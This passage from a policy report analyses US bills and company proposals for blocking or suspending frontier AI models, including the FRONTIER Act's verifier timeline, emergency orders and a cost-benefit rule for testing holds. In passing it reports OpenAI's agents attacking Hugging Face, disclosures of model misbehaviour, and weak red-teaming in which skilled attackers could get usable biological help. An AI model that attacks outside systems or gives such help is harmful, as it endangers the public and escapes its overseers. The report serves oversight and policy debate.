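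In September OpenAI also started a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and published six reports (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By then, state attorneys general had warned the company that it might have broken the law, and the AI Office had begun sending developers formal questions. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have disclosed without the warnings and questions.

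Developers seem most willing to act on criticism when the fix is cheap. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it kept GPT-5.3-Codex on sale despite the Midas Project's complaint about missing safeguards.

Companies can also fail to keep expensive promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. No regulator could enforce the pledge. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share.

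The Fable 5 dispute comes closest to a direct comparison between a request and an order. If David Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused the request, yet it strengthened the model's safeguards within three weeks of the order. The order changed what Anthropic did, but whether it made anyone safer depends on how serious the flaw was.

More evidence should be available after January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws start to apply and South Korea can begin imposing fines. Researchers could compare developers' safety reports from before and after that date. But they cannot repeat the study of the paper mills with AI developers, because most of these laws will cover the same few companies at once, leaving almost no others to compare them with.

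Reports might also improve because companies have better lawyers. A more convincing check would be to have outside testers repeat a random sample of each developer's evaluations every year, with the same access and enough time. If the laws work, the testers should find fewer dangers over time that the company missed.

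## Should governments be able to block a model, and what would pending US bills allow?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law letting an official block a frontier model because of inadequate safety test results. Several members had proposed new powers since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their bills differ in who could act, what evidence they would need and how long a model could be kept off the market.

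The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

### A bad report under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would place more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A company that had also earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, puts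 roughly five companies in this top group.

The verifier's job is broader than that of an Illinois auditor, who checks only whether a company kept its own promises. The verifier must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California does. It must report at least every six months. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, the following steps apply:

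| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report and recommended fixes to the developer and the Commerce Department |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or plans to do |
| 21 | The verifier signs an opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | The developer sends the opinion to the department and publishes the original report, with redactions |

If the opinion is still negative, the bill requires nothing more of the developer. The developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting its findings. But the listed violations do not include receiving a negative opinion or refusing to make recommended fixes. The developer could publish a report that calls its safeguards inadequate, change nothing and keep selling the model. It would not have to publish the verifier's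 later opinion of its response.

To put more pressure on a developer, officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether it had made the fixes, and a developer that refused would owe the daily penalty. Officials would also have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and a large developer that broke its own framework could owe $1 million a day. If those requirements called for testers as skilled as likely attackers, a developer that relied on 300 amateur attempts would be in violation.

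The bill would give verifiers a reason to be frank with the companies that pay them. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. It would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for clients, and the department would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules.

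The hypothetical developer, with revenue of $500 million a year, would be too small to need a verifier. An auditor might check that it had followed its framework, but nobody outside the company would routinely judge whether 300 plain requests for biological help were a good test.

### When the Commerce Secretary could stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model from a frontier developer of any size if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a verifier's report.

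The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk could qualify even if the harm itself would not happen soon. The Secretary could argue that a model able to help someone make a pathogen already presents such a risk, even if nobody is known to be trying to make one. The developer would answer that the word "imminent" adds almost nothing under this reading.

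The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing within the first 10 days, the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer could see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

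A final order would need written findings and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on current facts. A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the first renewal.

An emergency order could be much narrower than a shutdown, covering only certain users or uses, or applying only until the developer added a particular safeguard. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it and how the developer could remove the danger, if that were possible. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years.

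The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. Before a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on the grounds that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional.

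Under this bill, officials could have suspended Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners, but they would have had to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. The bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction might not have prevented the Fable letter, because the letter cited a different concern, the diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence.

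The July bill's emergency power would let officials stop a model if they could show it was dangerous, but not just because nobody had tested it properly. The power would be useful against the hypothetical developer if skilled red-teamers had obtained usable help in 60 of 300 attempts. The Secretary would still need to show that the help went beyond what people could already find, because the bill excludes information available in similar form from sources other than AI models. If amateurs had made the 300 attempts and all had failed, the results would not be evidence of any danger, imminent or otherwise.

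### Trahan's revision

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised the full text later. The update adds corrective orders, which could make a verifier's recommendation binding. For example, officials could order a developer to bring in trained biologists by a set date.

How much this helps with weak tests will depend on the wording. If officials had to show a serious risk before issuing a corrective order, they would face the same problem as the European Commission, which has to run the missing tests itself before it can demand a safeguard. An order that left the model on sale while it was being retested would also do little to protect the developer's users if the new tests took two months and went badly.

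### Other proposals in Congress

A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The three main negotiators, Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

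In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would provide for safety frameworks, outside checks and emergency authority over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to slow or shut down their models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

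Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part and handed over what officials asked for.

| Proposal | When officials could act | What would happen to the model | Penalties and checks | Status |
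|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | It presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Up to $10 million a day; hearing, then court review | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate draft | They judge it unsafe | No release | The company could go to federal court | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no text published |
| SAFE AI Act | It poses "a serious and immediate danger" | An emergency stop | Civil penalties; the sponsors promise due process | Outline published November 2026 |
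| AI Kill Switch Act | It could cause catastrophic harm | Slowing, suspension or shutdown | Consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director | Introduced July 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer has not complied with the testing programme | No deployment until it complies | At least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the only one in the table that would clearly keep a model off the market without evidence that it is dangerous. But a developer could still release a model with terrible test results, because the bill only requires developers to cooperate with the testing programme, not to pass its tests. In the invented case, the government would at least run some better tests before release. The Senate draft might cover both missing evidence and terrible results, if the final text lets officials treat an untested model as unsafe.

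*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) mentions another bill with mandatory requirements, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September.

None of these proposals has become law. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month, although one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a September committee session and for new language on containing models during tests (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

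### What the states would give up

A federal law that lets the government block models might also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. General consumer-protection and nuisance laws would still apply, so California could probably still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules.

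Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping limits on the states (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. ARI still objects that the limits on states have no end date.

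Replacing the state laws with an effective federal power could be a good trade, since none of the three states can block a model. It would be a bad trade if the federal verifiers were slow to start or a future Secretary never used the emergency power, because the states could not then step in.

### OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal rules in June 2026. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to let CAISI test each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a deployment or reverse an existing one.

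Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's attackers would get a chance to show what the 300 amateurs missed before the hypothetical developer released its model. That would be a real improvement on both weak testing and voluntary testing. But even if the attackers got usable help from the model 60 times, the company could still launch on schedule, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block the release.

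The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. An administration that disliked the tests could undermine them without changing the law, by cutting CAISI's staff until it missed every deadline. The institute also notes that the plan relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, and calls this the hardest part to pin down. OpenAI deserves some credit for leaving itself open to such suits, but they would come after the harm, and an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

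Each plan suits the company that proposed it. OpenAI's plan would give it a predictable launch date, and rivals that might skip a voluntary test would have to take one too. Officials asked OpenAI that same month to hold back GPT-5.6, so it had recently faced the uncertainty it wanted to avoid.

In June, Anthropic lost two models to a government order that set out no standard and little evidence. A statute that required written reasons and let companies challenge decisions in court would protect Anthropic better than the law officials used, even if it also gave them more power. Strict rules might also cost Anthropic less than competitors that have spent less on safety. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress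 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The new proposal goes much further.

These interests are a reason to read both plans closely, but not evidence that either is wrong. OpenAI's plan is clearly weak when a test has found a serious danger and the company still wants to launch, which is when a blocking power matters most.

### The case for a power to block

A power that officials can use only after harm has occurred is of little use when the harm cannot be undone. A fine will not bring back people killed by a pathogen, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

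Fines are also small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Even the FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day is less than 1% of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A bigger fine would help, but a company that believed it was racing for an enormous market might still pay it.

A developer also has the wrong incentives to make the final decision, because it keeps much of the profit from a release while others bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. ARI makes a version of this argument against the FRONTIER Act, which would let the company make the first decision about a risky model and let the government halt the model later. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations.

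Finally, whether or not Congress acts, officials will probably issue another improvised order like the one against Fable 5 the next time they are frightened. A statute could at least require them to give reasons, set an end date and defend the order before a judge. Opponents can fairly reply that Congress could forbid improvised orders without creating a new power. But that would leave nobody able to stop a model in a real emergency, and few legislators seem to want that.

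### Delay and politics

The most obvious drawback of a blocking power is that it would delay good models. Scientists would wait longer for help with their research, and security teams would wait longer for tools that find flaws before attackers do. These losses are hard to see, so a cautious official may ignore them. People will blame her if she approves a model that kills people, but hardly anyone will blame her if a discovery comes six months late.

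A deadline would limit the damage, but only if the reviewer has enough staff to meet it. An understaffed reviewer will either let models through without reviewing them or look for excuses to restart the review period.

Officials could also abuse the power. A president might delay the model of a company that had criticised him, or demand a favour in exchange for approving it. The court ruling on the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic makes this a serious worry. The FRONTIER Act has some good protections, including written findings, published final orders and notice to Congress within three days.

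It also has weak points. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would have to consult the department's new head of AI security but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department had already published methods for one, so the Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

The 45-day provisional order is the biggest risk. A company that believed the order was punishment for its speech might have to wait for a final order before a judge could hear that claim, because the exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law and to the Secretary's authority under it. If the provisional order simply expired, the company might never get a hearing in court, despite losing six weeks to its competitors. Judges might read the exception broadly to avoid that result. Congress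 could fix this by letting the court hear retaliation claims immediately.

However, political misuse would remain a danger even if officials had no statutory power to block a model. The court's finding of retaliation concerned a supply chain law, and the pressure on OpenAI in June came through requests and a reported phone call, which are harder for a company to challenge than a written order.

### Would it protect the biggest companies?

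A start-up with one model and a year's funding may not survive a long review, while large developers can afford lawyers, testers and a few months' delay. If approval became expensive enough, the companies that already had it would face less competition and might come to support the rules. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious when leading developers ask for regulation.

Size thresholds partly address this. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers for only about five companies, and a small company whose model stayed below 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations under it. But thresholds based on money and computing power can miss a small model trained for biology. The bill worsens this problem by letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learn to build dangerous models more cheaply. A rule based on what a model can do would be fairer and safer, though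 officials would need a way to find out which models to test.

### Do officials know enough?

It is reasonable to doubt that a body as small as CAISI could tell a dangerous model from a safe one better than the company that built it. If CAISI could block models, it might do so arbitrarily, or its approvals might reassure the public without good reason.

If five leading developers each released four major models a year, reviewers would have only 20 to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few companies, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors. A few dozen well-paid specialists with access to the models might be enough.

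The reviewer could also reject the 300 attempts without knowing more about the model than its developer does, once she learned who made them and how. She would need to know much more to decide that a well-tested model is still too dangerous. Congress could first let officials hold models that lack adequate tests, and require stronger evidence before they could refuse a model outright.

### Models out of reach

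An American blocking power would do little about a Chinese developer that posts its weights online. The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in American or foreign commerce, so it might legally apply, but a company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a fine of $10 million a day. An order would bind people who knowingly worked with the developer to evade the order, but perhaps not someone who downloaded the model independently.

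If American companies had to wait while foreign ones did not, users might switch to the foreign models, which could have weaker safeguards. That would leave the public less safe and the American companies poorer.

Blocking an American model achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. If the American model is well ahead, a hold gives hospitals, governments and software companies time to prepare before others catch up. This suggests a reviewer should compare a model with what people can already get, including from other AI models. The FRONTIER Act follows this approach only partly. It refers to help that is "not publicly available", but its separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information can be found outside AI models. Anthropic's argument that other models could do what Fable 5 did might therefore fail under the Act.

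### Options between release and refusal

A short hold would give reviewers much of the benefit of a blocking power with fewer drawbacks. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, q the chance that a proper test would reveal the danger, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the harm from the delay. If officials would act on what they found, a hold for testing is worthwhile when p × q × H > D.

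For the invented developer, a 30-day hold would cost about $41 million in sales. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage, and a good test has an 80% chance of finding the problem, the hold is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. If the possible harm is $10 billion, that figure falls to about 0.5%. A year-long hold would cost $500 million, and with $1 billion of possible harm it would be worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous were above about 60%. Lost sales are a crude measure because they leave out users' losses, which also grow with the length of the hold.

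A law could therefore let an official hold a model for 30 or 60 days because its tests were inadequate, without proof that the model is dangerous. The official would have to say which tests were missing. The hold would end once the developer had supplied those tests and they showed no serious problem, and the official could not repeat it for the same reason. Drug regulators have a similar power over clinical trials. The FRONTIER Act could include such a power by adding inadequate testing as a ground for a brief order.

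For anything longer, the law could require officials to persuade a judge, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. The Senate draft would instead let officials block a model and leave the company to sue. Lawsuits take time, and the wait hurts whichever side has to sue. Requiring a company to sue over a 30-day hold would be pointless, since the hold would probably end before the case did. For a refusal with no end date, the government should probably have to persuade a judge, which would also help the law survive a free-speech challenge.

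Officials could also allow a model to be released in stages. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 gave CAISI time for more tests while some users had access. The hypothetical developer could offer its model to the public with a strict biology filter, and give the unfiltered version only to laboratories whose identity it had checked. Skilled attackers would meanwhile try to break the filter, and if they succeeded, the company could withdraw the model from its own servers within hours.

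Staged release is riskier for a developer that plans to publish weights, because one early user can leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Such a developer could run the model on its own servers and publish the weights only after the reviewers had finished.
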